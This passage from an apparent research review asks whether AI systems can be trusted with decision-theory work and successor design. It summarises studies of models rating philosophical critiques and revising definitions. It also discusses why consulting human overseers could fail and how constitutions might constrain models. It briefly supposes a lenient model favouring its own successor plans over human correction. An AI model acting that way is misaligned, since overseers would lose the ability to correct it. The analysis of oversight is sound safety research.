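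People can judge such work by its output or by the process that produced it. For example, a physicist might judge a string theory textbook by checking its claims, while someone who can't follow them might look at the authors' reputation and who reviewed the book. For an AI, the equivalent of a reputation is evidence about how its behaviour carries over from questions people can check to questions they can't. Developers could train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones that they can still check, and use the result to estimate how far to trust it on problems they can't check.

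In decision theory, the questions with checkable answers are about what each theory recommends, and leading models already answer nearly all of these correctly on the benchmark described earlier. But judging whether to follow CDT is a different skill from identifying what it recommends. Kimi could still identify CDT's recommendations while its opinion on whether to follow them changed.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic, partly because philosophers agree more about which arguments are good than about which conclusions are true. He suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, finding people who miss them, and testing whether AI assistance helps those people find them. He also expects that AIs could do a huge amount of experimental research on how to evaluate AI before anyone has to trust them with conceptual work.

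#### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) applied the idea that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. They collected 951 critiques of short texts on subjects including decision theory, ethics and AI safety. Expert raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, such as how central its target was to the text and how successfully it attacked that target.

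One of the texts presents an argument for a moral conclusion from supposedly factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports a belief. The second premise introduces the moral claim, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Three human raters gave the faulty critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while the model Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

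GPT-5 was the best of the models tested. On 209 critiques that both Cooper and Oesterheld had rated, its scores differed from Cooper's by 0.208 on average, while Oesterheld's differed by 0.139. Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference and sometimes made them worse. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over well to philosophy.

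These models are now more than a year old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The results from the human raters are more lasting. Several raters scored the same 52 critiques independently, then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours. They resolved nearly all the large disagreements, leaving three. In one case they largely agreed on how strong a critique was but disagreed on whether its conclusion was true. This suggests that developers could train an AI to judge arguments about decision theory without first deciding which theory is correct.

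However, the AI would also learn the raters' blind spots. Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and the other main raters work closely with her. They have thought about decision theory much more than most people, but a group of committed two-boxers might well have scored some of the arguments differently.

#### What repeated criticism achieves

In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) tested something closer to a succession of AIs improving a theory. They started with simple definitions of 20 everyday concepts. One copy of a model proposed a counterexample to the definition, another revised the definition to handle it, and the process repeated. For example, a model objected to the definition of a game as "an activity done for fun" because a stressed professional can play poker without enjoying it. Five human raters all accepted that objection.

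Later rounds were much less productive. In chains of 50 rounds that mixed three companies' models, the definitions grew from 11 words to 95, but their accuracy stopped improving after about two rounds. The share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%. Showing the models the earlier rounds didn't help. In chains run by Claude Opus 4.5 alone, the model repeatedly added and dropped some requirements. For example, it added or dropped the requirement that an expert understand principles about four times per chain.

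Opus 4.5 judged the counterexamples and definitions in these chains, and it was more lenient than human raters about the counterexamples. It accepted 60% of a set of 60 from early rounds, while the raters accepted 32% on average. Many of the revisions therefore probably addressed problems that didn't exist. A model that was as lenient towards its own plans could do more harm under deference, where it may have to choose between its own plan for a successor and a human's correction.

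A chain of AIs revising a decision theory could go wrong in the same way, because the field has endless strange cases and no agreement on which ones a good theory must handle. Each generation might add an exception and count it as progress. The study used older models and ordinary concepts, and its human raters also often disagreed with one another. Drucker and Mahowald note that philosophers do improve their theories over long periods, and their study didn't test how people would do over a few dozen quick rounds.

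#### Training for truth-seeking

Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher John Wentworth have raised a more general objection to automating such research, which *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* summarises as "garbage-in, garbage-out". If people train an AI to do research they don't know how to do, it may learn to repeat their bad ideas convincingly.

The essay proposes rewarding the AI for how it forms beliefs, for instance how it responds to evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. Graders would use questions on which they have no strong opinion, such as how student loan policies will affect university enrolment, and avoid topics like gun control. Developers could then withhold everything published after 2020 and see whether the AI rediscovers the main results. To reduce bias further, they could train several AIs slightly differently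 and have them debate important questions.

This might produce good forecasters and scientists, but decision theory is a difficult case for it. Someone who understands Newcomb's problem well enough to grade an answer usually has a view on it already. Researchers could withhold a known theorem and see whether the AI finds it, but they can't run the same test for decision theory because nobody has established which theory is correct. One critic of the essay adds that bad research is worrying when people struggle to tell it from good work, which is also what Dai fears from an AI doing philosophy.

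### When asking human overseers would fail

An AI that is unsure about a commitment can ask people first, and Redwood Research expects AIs to do so, especially in the early stages. Asking would prevent many errors, but it would fail in at least three kinds of situations.

Overseers may share the AI's error. Most of the decision theorists in the PhilPapers survey favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An AI that consulted them about its successor would probably get approval for two-boxing even if two-boxing is a mistake, and an AI at a laboratory full of FDT enthusiasts would probably get approval for one-boxing even if that is the mistake. Overseers might also take correct behaviour for a malfunction. If a successor handed over $100 because of a coin toss it had already lost, an overseer might report a bug, whereas a defender of updateless decision theory (UDT) would say that the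 successor was behaving correctly. The overseers' approval would be even less of a check if they had learned their decision theory from an earlier model.

The decision may also have to be made too fast for people to review. Redwood imagines thousands of AIs or more, each working at perhaps 50 times human speed. If a review took people a week, each AI would lose the equivalent of almost a year's work. Redwood accepts that consulting humans could eventually become too slow to be competitive. The delay does more harm in a commitment race, because a rival that doesn't have to wait for approval can lock in its demand first. Overseers could approve some responses in advance, but only to situations they had foreseen.

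The hardest case to guard against is an AI that doesn't realise it is making a commitment. A rule such as "ask before doing anything irreversible" protects people only if the AI recognises when it applies. An AI researcher that decides to score copies of its successor separately has no reason to think it is binding anybody. It would record the choice as a technical detail, and a human reading the record would probably see it the same way. The Center on Long-Term Risk is planning tests for unwise commitments, which might show how often models fail to recognise that they are making one.

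Developers could rely less on the AI's judgement by listing the changes that always need human approval. The list might include changes to how interactions with other agents are scored in training, what promises a successor may make, and which starting beliefs an updateless successor would use. Reviewers would then have to approve many routine changes, and people who approve hundreds of harmless changes tend to stop reading them closely.

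### Rules in constitutions and model specifications

Some AI companies publish a constitution or model specification, a document that sets out how their models should behave. Such a document could include a rule about commitments or decision theory that applies to every model the company trains, including models that work on successors.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models addresses the related question of what ethics a model should follow. Bentham's Bulldog approves of its wording on this point, and thinks that constitutions should commit a model to the true moral theory if there is one, and otherwise to a reasonable compromise between moral theories. Such a commitment wouldn't settle a model's decision theory, because two models could agree completely about what is good and still act differently towards a blackmailer who had predicted their response.

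Redwood Research would have the AIs follow a specification that keeps them corrigible, and would expect them to work out what its vaguer terms mean as they became more capable. Interpreting those terms could introduce further errors. If the specification forbade "irreversible commitments", for example, a successor would have to decide, using its existing decision theory, whether the term covered a change in its own starting beliefs.

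A specification could include more modest guidance without taking a side. Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen suggest in the Manifund proposal that a model giving advice could usefully consider what would happen if every copy of it gave the same advice. Recommending a quiet road to one driver helps that driver, but if all the copies recommend it to everyone, they cause a traffic jam. CDT can support the same habit when a developer chooses one rule for all the copies, since that choice causes what each of them does.
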